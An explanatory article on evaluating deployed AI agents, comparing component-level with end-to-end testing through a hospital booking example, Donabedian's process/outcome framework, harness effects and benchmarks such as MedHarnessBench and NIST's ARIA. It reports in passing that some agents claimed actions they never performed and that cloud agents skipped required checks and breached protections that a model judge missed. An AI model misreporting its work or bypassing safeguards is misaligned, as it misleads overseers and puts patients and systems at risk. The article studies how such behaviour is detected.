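# Component-level and end-to-end evaluation of deployed AI agents

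## What is evaluated: the model, the agent and the deployed system

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal over many steps by taking in information, acting, taking in the result and acting again. Its core is a language model, a program that generates text in response to text. Ordinary software around the model turns that text into actions, such as sending a message or changing a record. When an organisation deploys the agent, the deployed system also includes employees and customers.

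Evaluators test deployed AI agents in two ways. In component-level evaluation, they test one part, most often the model, and judge that part's own behaviour. In end-to-end evaluation, they run the whole system, either in a simulated environment or in real use, and judge its final result. People in medicine have debated a similar question since the 1960s, whether to judge doctors by what they do or by what happens to their patients, and much of their vocabulary applies to agents. But "the whole system" must be defined first, because people differ considerably on what it includes.

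### A booking agent, step by step

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to book follow-up appointments. After a patient goes home from a scan, a doctor writes a referral to a specialist clinic. Six things then have to go right, and an evaluator could measure each one.

1. The agent reads the referral: the share of referrals from which it extracts the right clinic, reason and test results.
2. The agent sets the urgency: how often its grade matches the one a panel of clinicians gives the same referral.
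3. The agent books a slot: the share of runs that leave a valid appointment in the hospital's database, within the waiting time that the agent's urgency grade allows.
4. Staff approve the booking: the share of wrong bookings that they catch.
5. The patient attends: the attendance rate.
6. The clinic treats the illness in time: the share of patients with a confirmed illness who start treatment within the recommended period.

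An agent can score perfectly at step 3 after making a mistake at step 2. If it grades an urgent case as routine at step 2 and then finds a slot within the routine waiting time at step 3, the patient waits too long even though the booking is valid.

Researchers already test agents on the kind of work done in this hypothetical hospital. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks with a scoring rule) for health agents that talk to patients. It scores triage (how well the agent judges urgency) separately from workflow (referrals and follow-up). A jury of language models assigns the scores, and its criteria for triage and safety are based on clinicians' rules. These scores cover steps 1 to 3 but not the rest of the list.

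### From the model to the hospital

The model is the smallest part that people normally test. To take actions such as making a booking, it needs a harness, the software that gives it instructions, memory and tools and runs its actions in a loop. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write this relation as *Agent* = *H*[*M*], a harness *H* applied to a model *M*.

In each turn of the loop, the harness converts raw outside signals, such as a database reply or an error message, into a form the model can use. It then assembles a context from the goal, the history so far and anything it has kept in memory. The model generates a proposal from that context alone. The harness checks the proposal against permissions and budgets, and either carries it out or rejects it. The model therefore has no direct access to the hospital's calendar. It generates a request for a cardiology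 slot on Tuesday, and the harness turns the request into a database entry or rejects it because a field is missing. In this scheme, the calendar and the rule for whether a booking counts as a success are both outside the agent.

The deployed system is larger still. It consists of the model, harness, tools, safeguards, staff and users, working together in a real setting. It includes the clerk at step 4 and the patient who may not turn up at step 5.

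Published scores often leave out the harness, even though it can change which model scores higher. Zhang and colleagues ran 45 software-repair tasks four times each. In a harness called Codex CLI, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview solved 36% and MiniMax M3 solved 31%. In another harness, OpenCode, MiniMax solved 63% and DeepSeek solved 32%.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected similar cases in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own harness. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standardised harness. They conclude that the harness often matters more than the model, but only for long tasks and models of roughly equal strength. This restriction is sensible, since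 nobody has shown that a good harness makes up for a far weaker model. They also complain that people read the same score as a property of the model, a sign of the field's progress and a property of the agent. They consider only the last reading well defined.

### Which claim a test supports

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, address the same confusion by starting with what the evaluator wants to know. Two models might score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness under the same conditions, the difference supports a claim about the models, but only within that harness. If each model ran in an agent tuned by its own team, the scores compare the agents, and the difference can't be attributed to the models. To support a claim about robustness, an evaluator might instead keep one candidate and deliberately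 change its surroundings, for example by replacing a stored copy of the web with the live one or cutting the budget.

They reduce this to two decisions that an evaluator should declare in advance. The candidate boundary defines which parts belong to what is being compared. The condition policy specifies whether everything outside the boundary stays the same or varies according to a plan. Any other difference between candidates is a confound.

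In their motor-racing analogy, engineers can run an engine on a test bench or time a whole car around a Formula 1 circuit. Both measurements are valid, but a faster lap does not prove that the engine is better, because the driver, tyres and strategy also affect the time.

Holding everything outside the model constant is difficult. The same model weights (the numbers that training produces) can give different outputs for the same input on different inference engines, the programs that run a model. In an agent, a small early difference can change the next action and everything after it. A cloud provider's content filter can also block a request before the model generates anything, and a score that counts only right answers records the block as the model's failure.

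A hospital manager who wants to replace the model inside an existing booking agent needs the claim about models, ideally from a test in the same harness. A manager choosing between two vendors needs the claim about agents. A hospital deciding whether to keep the agent at all needs a claim about the deployed system, which includes the clerks and patients. Zhu and colleagues consider only models and complete agents as candidates, but their reasoning extends fairly easily to the deployed system. The evaluator includes the clerks and patients in what is tested, and then has to say what stayed fixed, which in a working hospital may be very little.

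*Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to reporting in health care. Under its rule, researchers must state the level of evidence for every result and must not use the result to make a stronger claim about deployment than that evidence supports. The rule would limit the claims that many existing studies could make. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) cites a systematic review of 519 studies of language models in health care, in which 5% of studies used data from real patient care, 4.6% considered deployment, and 95.4% used accuracy as the main measure.

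### Where the end is

The end in "end-to-end" depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, defines the outcome of a test run as the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. This is a good definition for testing an agent, and much better than trusting what the agent says, but it doesn't cover whether the traveller arrives. Likewise, a valid appointment in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of the hospital's software) is an end-to-end result for the booking agent but only step 3 of 6 for the patient.

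In software engineering, results can differ widely depending on where an end-to-end evaluation stops. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified passes an agent's code change if it passes automated tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined whether the people who maintain the code would accept such changes. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would, so METR does not treat the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The finding does show that passing tests in the sandbox was an intermediate result for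 the maintainers, just as a maintainer's acceptance is for the people who use the software.

A test can also understate how well an agent performs. Anthropic describes a simulated airline task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the booking policy. The loophole gave the customer a better result than the answer the test's designers had expected.

### Structure, process and outcome

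Health researchers use three standard terms, structure, process and outcome, when deciding where along such a sequence to measure. The terms come from *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005) by Avedis Donabedian, a physician at the University of Michigan. Structure is the setting of care, including buildings, equipment, staff qualifications and how an institution organises its staff. Process is the care itself, for instance whether the doctor took a full history, ordered the right tests and justified the treatment. Outcome is what happens to the patient, measured by recovery, restored function and survival.

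The table applies the three kinds of measure to agents. The medical examples come from *Types of Health Care Quality Measures* by AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality.

| Kind of measure | In medicine | In an agent system | In the booking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Ratio of providers to patients | Choice of model, harness, tools and permissions; staff available to review | Clerks on duty per hundred bookings |
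| Process | Share of people with diabetes who had their blood sugar tested | Steps in the trajectory, the full record of one run | Agreement with clinicians on urgency |
| Outcome | Share of patients who died as a result of surgery | What changes for the people the system serves | Share of ill patients who start treatment in time |

People often draw Donabedian's three categories, structure, process and outcome, as separate boxes. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of his article, Berwick and Fox (2016) note that interpreters tend to oversimplify him. Donabedian warned against a simple split between means and ends. He preferred an "unbroken chain" in which each result is a means to the next, and he classed the intermediate results as process. By his rule, the booked slot is a process measure for the hospital, although a developer would call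 it the outcome.

He also claimed only that "good process increases the likelihood of good outcomes" (quoted in *An Inclusive Framework for Collaboration between Midwives and Traditional Birth Attendants*), not that it guarantees them. In the 1966 article, he described the relationships among the three kinds as "not fully understood" and asked researchers to validate every link between neighbouring events. The more links they skip, the weaker the inference. An evaluator who finds that the booking agent grades urgency well, and concludes that patients get treated sooner, has skipped the booking, the clerk and the patient's journey to the clinic. In medicine, a measure that stands in for a later result in this way is called a surrogate endpoint.

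Two decades later, in *Commentary on Some Studies of the Quality of Care* (1987), Donabedian argued that the dependence runs in both directions. An assessor can use either a process or an outcome to judge quality if the causal link between them is valid, and neither if it is not. This is less obvious for outcomes, but it holds for the booking agent. If attendance rises after the hospital installs the agent, but the cause is a new bus route, the hospital can't use the attendance rate to judge the agent, even though the rate is accurate. In his view, a preference for process or outcome has to rest on practical grounds such as timeliness, ease of measurement or available information. Hospitals have since tested how well the two agree.

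### Where the mapping is loose

Component-level and end-to-end evaluation differ in how much of the system the evaluator runs, while process and outcome measures differ in whether the evaluator grades the steps or the result. Component-level evaluation often goes with process measures and end-to-end evaluation with outcome measures, but an evaluator can also take a process measure from an end-to-end run. For example, the evaluator can run the complete booking agent and then grade its trajectory by checking whether it looked up the scan result before it set the urgency.

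The model does not fit a single category in the table either. As something the hospital buys, it belongs under structure, along with staff qualifications, but its behaviour on a particular referral belongs under process. Donabedian faced a similar problem with doctors. He distinguished the care they provide from their capacity to provide it, which he thought researchers might assess with hypothetical test cases. Most model benchmarks test capacity in this sense. His article also deals almost entirely with the encounter between physician and patient, and Berwick and Fox list the understanding of care as a system among the things he could only glimpse. The nested levels of model, agent and deployed system supply some of what his scheme lacks.

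An evaluator can reset the sandbox and give the same referral to the same agent again, or to an agent with a different model. This is an advantage over hospitals, which cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point and so have to compare different patients and correct statistically for how ill they were. Repeated runs do vary, however. *When Agents Fail* reports that MiniMax M3 in the OpenCode harness solved 63% of the software tasks on an average attempt and 82% at least once in four attempts. A single run per task would not have shown this difference. The evaluator also loses the advantage at step 4, because the clerk remembers yesterday's referral and there is only one chance to treat the patient in time.

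Scale is the other large difference. A surgeon works in one hospital or a few, while one model can run inside thousands of systems with different harnesses, staff and users. A fault in the model can affect all of them at once, which is a good reason to test the model by itself. But the same behaviour can have different effects in different systems. Donabedian gives the example of doctors who fixed a congenitally dislocated hip in one position. This was considered good medicine for white patients but could cripple Navajo patients, who spent much of their time sitting on the floor or in the saddle. Similarly, a model that grades doubtful referrals as urgent may save lives in a hospital with open slots but make the sickest patients wait longer in a hospital with none.

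## How the two kinds of evaluation are carried out

An evaluator can test how well the booking agent grades urgency using a set of referrals and the grades that clinicians gave them, but needs patients, clerks, a clinic and several months to find out whether patients get treated sooner. Most of the practical differences between component-level and end-to-end evaluation follow from these different requirements.

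### Testing one part

To test only the model's choice of tool, an evaluator writes or records the context that the harness would have assembled just before that choice, including the instructions, the referral and any earlier tool results. They give the model this fixed context, let it generate one proposal, and stop before the harness carries it out. Then they compare the proposal with an answer key and repeat the test over a few hundred contexts.

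*Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes checks of this kind for agents that manage cloud computing, the rented servers and storage that companies run their software on. One check records whether the agent picked the right tool, such as the monitoring tool rather than the audit tool. Another covers arguments, the values that the model passes to a tool, and catches errors such as giving a region's name instead of a server's ID when asking to enlarge the server. To test error handling, evaluators make a tool fail on purpose and watch what the agent does next. The result depends partly on the tool, because an error message like "insufficient permissions" points to a remedy, while "operation failed" can lead the agent to repeat the same call.

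Evaluating an agent's memory requires measuring both precision, the share of retrieved facts that were relevant, and recall, the share of relevant facts that the agent retrieved. In one scenario, agents had to find out why a payment service had slowed down. On questions that required linking several facts, their precision was 100% but their recall was 26.5%. Measuring precision alone would not have revealed that they missed almost three quarters of the facts they needed.

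Refusal tests need both harmful and harmless requests for a similar reason. If the test set contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) lists such one-sided test sets among the common causes of misleading agent scores. It gives an example of the reverse case, in which a test that rewards only searching produces agents that search all the time.

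The last step is to combine the results, and the method can change the score considerably. Suppose the booking agent makes 900 calendar look-ups and 100 urgent escalations, and gets every look-up and half of the escalations right. The average over all calls is 95%. If the evaluator averages within each tool first and then across the tools, the score is 75%. A hospital should probably use the second score or, better still, look at the escalations separately.

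Frozen inputs leave out the agent's own earlier mistakes. In a real run, an agent that misread the referral at step 1 would start step 2 with the wrong clinic or a missing test result. The frozen context contains a correct reading, so the test measures how well the model grades urgency when step 1 has gone right. Frozen inputs also can't respond to the agent. A real patient may answer a question about pain with a story about a neighbour, and the agent has to ask again. If the evaluator simulates tool failures, the test covers only the failures they thought of.

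Some omissions are accidental. El Filali and Bedar describe servers that silently cut off the end of a prompt when it exceeds the model's limit, so the model never receives the question and the evaluator records a wrong answer.

### Testing the whole system

The end-to-end test that takes the fewest resources is a final-state check in a sandbox. The evaluator first resets the environment, since files left over from one run can help or hinder the next. The evaluator then lets the agent run until it stops and inspects what has changed. El Filali and Bedar recommend checking the simulated mail server's log to find out whether the agent sent an email.

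As in Anthropic's flight example, the agent's own report is not enough to show that the task was done. A model can tell the patient "I have booked your appointment" when it never sent a request to the calendar, when the harness rejected the request, or when it booked the slot for the wrong patient. *PatientAgentBench* found that the weakest of its ten models often reported actions they had never carried out. A database check catches these failures, as long as it looks at more than the new appointment. A query for the new row alone would pass a run in which the agent also cancelled somebody else's slot.

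A final-state check usually starts from a complete written instruction, but real users reveal what they want bit by bit. Evaluators therefore add a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer or patient. In *PatientAgentBench*, the simulated patient has a personality and a health record, and the agent has 15 tools for tasks such as managing appointments and prescriptions. Across 1,200 scenarios, pass rates for triage ran from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. Agents often carried out an administrative request without first asking about symptoms. A check of the appointments database would not have found this problem, because the tool calls could all be correct. Simulated patients are probably more coherent than somebody in pain. The scoring, done by a jury of models, is also approximate. Its adjacent agreement with clinicians, which counts scores one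 point apart as agreement, was 79–93%.

Shadow running replaces the simulated cases with real ones. The hospital feeds each incoming referral to the agent and stores its proposed booking, while the clerks go on booking as before. This tests the agent on duplicate referrals and missing pages without putting patients at risk. But clerks and patients never see the proposals, so shadow running can't show whether clerks would become careless about checking them or whether patients would miss the appointments the agent chose. Comparing the proposals with the clerks' bookings also requires care, because when they differ, the agent may be right.

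A field test shows how people use the agent and respond to it, but not what would have happened without it. Randomized trials provide that comparison by assigning patients or clinics at random to the agent or to the usual procedure, so they give the strongest evidence of the agent's effect.

Monitoring continues after the hospital adopts the agent. It covers far more cases than a trial and can reveal rare failures or a slow decline, but it shows cause less reliably because other things change in the meantime. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe signals from real use, such as customer complaints and withdrawn code changes, as "closest to ground truth but delayed and confounded". They cite data showing that maintainers accepted 35–64% of 456,000 code contributions that agents made to 61,000 software projects, while the best-known scores on SWE-bench Verified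 are above 70%. The gap is large and in the direction that METR's review of code changes would suggest, but it doesn't measure the benchmark's error exactly because the real contributions were different tasks from those in the benchmark.

### Success over repeated runs

An agent that succeeds today may fail on the same task tomorrow, so evaluators run each task several times. Let *p* be the probability of success in one run, estimated as the number of successes divided by the number of runs. If runs are independent, two formulas follow:

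- pass@k, the probability of at least one success in *k* runs, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.
- pass^k, the probability that all *k* runs succeed, is *p*ᵏ.

El Filali and Bedar give the example of a flight-rebooking agent that succeeds 70% of the time. Its pass@3 is about 97% and its pass^3 is 34.3%. Pass@3 suits a programmer who generates three solutions and keeps the best, while pass^3 suits an airline whose agent serves three customers in a row, each of whom needs a correct ticket.

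These formulas apply to one task at a time, so it is a mistake to put a benchmark's average into them. If an agent always solves seven of ten tasks and never solves the other three, its average is again 70%, but pass@3 and pass^3 are also 70%, because repetition changes nothing. Real agents fall between this case and one in which every task is equally hard. If every software-repair task had been equally hard for MiniMax M3 in OpenCode, its average of 63% would have given a pass@4 of about 98%. The actual figure was 82%, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. This is useful to know before deployment, because a retry helps with random failures but not with tasks the agent can't do.

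### MedHarnessBench

Some evaluators score the steps and the result of the same run separately. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) does this with 342 health-care tasks from three existing benchmarks. In 100 tasks, the agent retrieves information, places orders and writes notes in a simulated patient record. In 135, it handles insurance approvals and appeals through a web portal. The other 107 involve medical images, reports and calculations. *MedHarnessBench* still uses the original benchmarks' scorers to determine whether each task succeeded.

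Tang and Wang then grade the trajectory on seven process measures. Four concern the work: whether the agent completed the required actions, used its tools properly, collected the right evidence for the right patient, and kept the steps in order. The other three concern safety: whether an auditor could reconstruct the run, whether the agent verified important changes, and whether it stayed within its permissions.

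Each process measure combines several indicators. An indicator must give direct evidence of the behaviour and must not improve when the agent's work gets worse. The measures exclude the precision of retrieved evidence, for example, because an agent can raise it by retrieving fewer facts. Indicators do not have to correlate with task success, because an agent can behave correctly and still fail, or succeed despite behaving incorrectly.

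Choosing indicators by judgement rather than by their correlation with success is sensible for safeguards. Suppose the sandbox nearly always saves an order to the right patient's record. An agent that checks the record afterwards will then succeed about as often as one that doesn't, so the correlation between checking and success will be close to zero. An evaluator who kept only indicators that correlate with success would drop this check, although it matters a great deal in the rare case that an order goes to the wrong patient. The drawback is that the case for each indicator depends on the judgement of the people who chose it. Donabedian asked researchers to validate the link between a process and its result, and here that link is partly assumed.

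Under the scoring rules, an indicator counts only if the agent had an opportunity to show the behaviour, so a run without errors is not scored on error recovery. Valid individual steps earn no credit for required work that the agent left unfinished. A critical breach of permissions sets the conduct score to zero regardless of everything else.

Tang and Wang ran eight models on every task, three times in the benchmark's original setup and three times with MedHarness, a harness that they built for health care. The model, instructions, tools and budget stayed the same. MedHarness raised pass@3 in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and the verification score in 23 of 24. The two did not always move together, as these results from the insurance portal show:

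| Model | Verification, original → MedHarness | Task success (pass@3), original → MedHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.375 → 0.677 | 0.252 → 0.481 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.341 → 0.572 | 0.193 → 0.178 |

Both models verified their work much more often, but only Qwen completed more tasks. On the same portal, GPT-5.4 got further through the average task but finished fewer tasks. Its score for completed subtasks rose from 0.543 to 0.633, while its pass@3 fell from 0.267 to 0.105.

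To check that the process measures respond to the right faults, Tang and Wang took recorded trajectories and damaged each in one way. For example, they might delete the step in which the agent verified an order and leave the final answer unchanged. For all seven kinds of damage, the intended measure fell the most on average. When they guessed the fault in a single trajectory from the measure that fell the most, they were right about 76% of the time, compared with roughly 14% for random guessing. For mismatched patient evidence, they were right only 46% of the time. The test is easier than real diagnosis because the researchers removed the same evidence they count when scoring, and a real trajectory may contain several faults at once.

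The results also call for caution because Tang and Wang designed both the harness and the process measures, and a harness that prompts agents to verify their work will naturally do well on a verification score. Their comparison with general-purpose harnesses covers only 20 tasks per benchmark. On the 20 patient-record tasks, MedHarness raised GPT-5.5's pass@3 from 0.31 to 0.72, but on all 100 tasks it rose only from 0.38 to 0.45. If both figures come from the same runs, pass@3 did not improve on average across the other 80 tasks. Pass@3 is also a generous measure for medicine, where an order normally has to be right the first time. Tang and Wang say that their results don't establish safety in real care.

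### Finished tasks with missing steps

Akshathala and colleagues developed their cloud-management checks after testing agents in production with MontyCloud, a cloud-management company. They noticed agents completing tasks while departing from company policy, which the existing evaluation did not detect. They then used synthetic data to build three scenarios from such incidents and ran each three times with GPT-4o.

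In the security scenario, the agent had to close off a storage folder that had exposed sensitive data to the public, without cutting off the services entitled to use it. It completed the task in every run, but it followed the required order of diagnosis before action only 33% of the time and never looked up which other services depended on the folder. The final state was correct because no service happened to break, but the same behaviour with another folder could take a working service offline.

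The cost-saving scenario gave the opposite result. The agent had to shut down underused servers, and its completion rate was 0% because it stopped to ask for permission. Company policy required that approval, so part of this "failure" was behaviour the company wanted. A completion score does not distinguish between an agent that stops for approval and one that loses track of the task.

In the third scenario, the payment-service investigation, a language model read the logs and gave the agents 100% for completion and 100% for safety. Checks written as ordinary code showed that the agents had met their objective in 33% of runs and had violated protections on live servers an average of twice per run. Nine runs of an older model are weak evidence of how often today's agents skip steps, but they show that a completed task can hide a skipped step and that an automated judge can miss both unmet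 objectives and violated protections.

### The case against coding benchmarks

Most published scores for software agents are based only on the final result of a run. Gorinova and five colleagues argue that this has made coding benchmarks a poor guide for people who build agents. All six work at Tessl, a company that has published its own methods for evaluating parts of coding agents, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

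One of their three complaints is that a single score combines the effects of the model and its harness, as the comparisons in the previous section also showed. They give an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 79.8% across nine harnesses. The lowest score came with Claude Code, the model developer's own harness, even though Claude Code had raised the score of Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro. A harness that suits one set of tasks may suit another badly.

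SWE-bench grades agents with tests based on one reference solution, the change that a human programmer originally made, so an agent that solves the problem with a different design can fail. Weak tests also let incorrect code pass. One study found that 7.8% of the code changes that SWE-bench counted as successful failed the developers' own tests.

Their third complaint is that the scores don't show how each component performed. A single long task can take hours and produce only a single pass or fail. If the agent fails, the cause might be the model, the instructions, a tool or a faulty test, and the developer has to remove or replace parts one at a time to find out. They compare this with software engineering, where programmers write unit tests for single functions and integration tests for the whole program. An integration test is closer to real use than a unit test but doesn't identify the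 broken part.

The paper proposes that developers test each component while holding the rest of the system constant. Some methods for this already exist. In mutation testing, for example, a program inserts bugs into the code, and the test suite is scored by the share it catches. The paper acknowledges that such evaluations are rare for coding agents. It agrees with the objection that end-to-end scores reflect real use, and supports using both kinds of evaluation. It answers the objection that component tests cost too much by arguing that choosing systems on misleading scores already costs developers more. That is plausible, but the paper measures neither cost and gives no evidence that teams with component scores build better agents.

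Developers commonly get more modest advice, which is to measure task success first and examine the steps only to diagnose failures. One reason is that an agent can often reach a result by several valid routes, and El Filali and Bedar consider it an evaluation error to penalize a correct outcome because the agent called its tools in an unexpected order. This approach also saves work, since nobody has to write an answer key for every step. But it misses problems in runs that succeed. At MontyCloud, the security agent that skipped its checks had a completion rate of 100%, so a developer who followed the advice strictly would never have opened its logs. It seems better to read a sample of successful runs as well, and to make a few steps compulsory where a mistake would be serious.

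### What agent studies measure

In *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025) surveyed what researchers measure when they evaluate agents. They screened 138 papers from January 2023 to April 2025 and kept 84 that proposed or applied a way to evaluate agents. They then recorded which of four categories of measures each paper included.

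| Category | Examples | Share of the 84 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Task success, accuracy, speed | 83% |
| Safety and governance | Robustness, compliance, explainability | 53% |
| Human-centred | Trust, usability, fit with people's work | 30% |
| Economic | Cost savings, return on investment | 30% |

Only 15% of the papers had both technical and human-centred measures, and 5% followed a system over time. Of the technical measures, 72% referred to a formal benchmark, while 18% of the human-centred measures and 12% of the economic ones used a validated instrument, such as a pretested questionnaire.

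The counts overstate coverage, because a paper with one robustness test counts as covering safety just as much as a paper devoted to the subject. They also don't divide neatly into component-level and end-to-end evaluation. Task success, which Jafari Meimandi and colleagues class as technical, is an end-to-end measure if the agent ran in a complete sandbox. The review does show that researchers seldom studied an agent's effects on the people who use it. From this the reviewers conclude that the industry's claims about productivity are premature. That is fair for published research, but companies may have private measurements of savings that the review could not include.

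### NIST's three levels of testing

The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which tests AI systems at three levels. According to NIST, model testing confirms claimed capabilities, red teaming stresses the system to induce risks, and field testing examines good and bad effects under regular use. Despite its name, model testing involves sending fixed prompts to a complete application, not just a model. The system is the same at all three levels, but the user is a script in model testing, an attacker in red teaming, and an ordinary person in field testing.

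*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot had three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around dietary needs, and planning a trip. In the television task, plot spoilers stood in for confidential information. Red teamers tried to extract them, while field testers asked about a series they might want to watch. An application could break its rules by releasing forbidden content or by withholding permitted content, so the pilot did not test only whether applications refused when they should.

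Annotators labelled 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. The evaluators combined these into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. NIST (2025) published three examples:

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

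NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, since each did a different task, but comparing the levels within one row is informative. Fixed prompts made applications A and B look safer than they did with people. They made application C look less safe, possibly because its script was demanding, with a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". An evaluator therefore couldn't correct the scripted score by adding a standard margin. The overall score in each example equals the worst of the three levels, so that a good result at one level doesn't hide a bad one at another.

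The pilot's field test still did not measure real outcomes. Testers received instructions that began "Suppose you want to", and they reported on a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the recommended meal. Nobody recorded whether they cooked it or whether it made anyone ill. Annotation was also difficult. In the initial round, 111 of the 741 answers to whether an application had broken its rules were "unable to determine".

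Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single performance number is often insufficient for such complex systems. ARIA does not certify products, according to the same article. On 18 September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the elements of an ARIA-style evaluation. NIST also runs a separate programme that is closer to component-level evaluation. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that developers can volunteer their models for tests on unseen data, beginning with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

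The applications in the ARIA pilot were chatbots that exchanged messages with testers. Evaluating an agent that books a trip or orders food would also require checking what it actually did. In April 2026, NIST listed research on measuring and evaluating agents among its continuing work (NIST, 2026).

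## Process measures against outcome measures in hospitals

Donabedian thought assessors should choose between process and outcome measures on practical grounds. Others have argued for one or the other on principle, and researchers have since compared the two in thousands of hospitals. Process scores and death rates agree much less than most people would expect, but this finding is easy to misinterpret.

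### The dispute up to 1979

Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon, argued in the early twentieth century that hospitals should judge care by its end results. In 1974 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine agreed, declaring that "Quality should be measured by results". One member, Mildred Morehead, dissented because she thought too much emphasis on outcomes would harm efforts to improve medical practice. McAuliffe (1979), in *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care*, examined the arguments on both sides and called the choice between process and outcome measures a "major unsettled issue" among experts.

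The main argument for measuring outcomes is that the purpose of medicine is health, so assessors should measure health. They then don't have to settle which treatment method is best, and a patient's recovery also reflects things that are hard to put on a checklist, such as a doctor's judgement. The designers of an outcome audit for American hospitals also objected that a process checklist can run to dozens of items for most diagnoses, and that nobody had shown that many of those items help patients. A strict checklist also penalises a doctor who gets a good result by another route. El Filali and Bedar raise the same objection to tests that fix the order of an agent's tool calls.

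McAuliffe replied that some patients die despite excellent care and others recover despite poor care. An assessor wants to know whether the care was acceptable, and the direct way to find out is to examine it.

The main dispute was over treatments that nobody had tested in a trial. Advocates of outcome measures said that in these cases only the results could show whether a doctor had chosen well. McAuliffe pointed out that researchers run randomized trials because many other things affect results, including how ill the patients were to begin with. The same things affect the results in ordinary hospital records, and an auditor has no randomization to control for them. If uncontrolled results are too ambiguous to show that a treatment works, they are also too ambiguous to show that a doctor's care was bad. This argument seems right, but it doesn't justify a process checklist based only on opinion.

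He also objected that people accepted outcome measures at face value. A death certificate may be good evidence that a patient died but poor evidence about the care the patient received. In one study of surgery, Stanford researchers scored hospitals on five outcome measures. The hospitals differed significantly on three of them but not on the other two, one of which was death alone. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, every recorded characteristic of hospitals and surgeons explained at most 1% of the variation in outcomes. A separate study of 42 hospitals found a correlation of only 0.09 between the death rate and the rate of complications after surgery. An assessor who measures outcomes therefore has to choose which ones to use, and may reach a different verdict depending on the choice.

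Outcome measures can also fail to show whether staff took precautions against rare dangers. A check for drug allergies helps only patients with an allergy, and an audit of 50 cases may include none. The results will then look the same whether or not staff did the check. Similarly, an outcome measure could miss that MontyCloud's cloud-security agent closed a storage folder without looking up which services depended on it.

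McAuliffe concluded only that there was little reason to prefer outcome measures, not that process measures were better. Researchers had studied process measures more often, but with methods so weak that the validity of process measures was also "virtually unknown".

### How many cases a comparison needs

A later argument for process measures is that they are more statistically sensitive than outcome measures, meaning they are better able to show a real difference in quality with a realistic number of cases.

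Suppose a hospital wants to compare two versions of its booking agent on something that either happens or doesn't, such as a correct urgency rating. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true rates with the two versions. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value of *z*₁ depends on the significance level, which is the accepted risk of declaring a difference when there is none. At the usual 5%, allowing for a difference in either direction, *z*₁ is 1.96. The value of *z*₂ depends on the power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference. At 80% power, *z*₂ is 0.84. The first term is therefore 2.80², or 7.84. The square brackets contain the variation due to chance. The last term has the largest effect because the difference is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of cases.

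If the new version raises the share of correct urgency ratings from 80% to 90%, the sum in brackets is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 and the squared difference is 0.01. The hospital then needs 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196 referrals for each version.

If the hospital instead measures the share of patients whose serious illness it misses, and the new version cuts that share from 2.0% to 1.6%, the hospital needs about 17,300 patients for each version. The bracketed part of the formula is about 0.0353, and the squared difference is 0.000016.

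Both calculations could describe the same improvement. Suppose that 4% of wrong ratings lead to a missed illness, and that another 1.2% of patients have an illness missed for reasons the agent doesn't affect, such as a lost test result. Cutting wrong ratings from 20% to 10% then cuts the misses they cause from 0.8% of patients to 0.4%, and total misses from 2.0% to 1.6%. With 196 patients in each group, the hospital would expect about four misses with the old version and three with the new one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

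For an agent, the gap is probably wider than the formula suggests, because both versions can rate the same referrals. This usually takes fewer cases than comparing separate groups, which a test of patients' outcomes still has to do. But the smaller test shows only that the ratings improved. The claim that patients benefit depends on the assumed 4%, which needs separate evidence.

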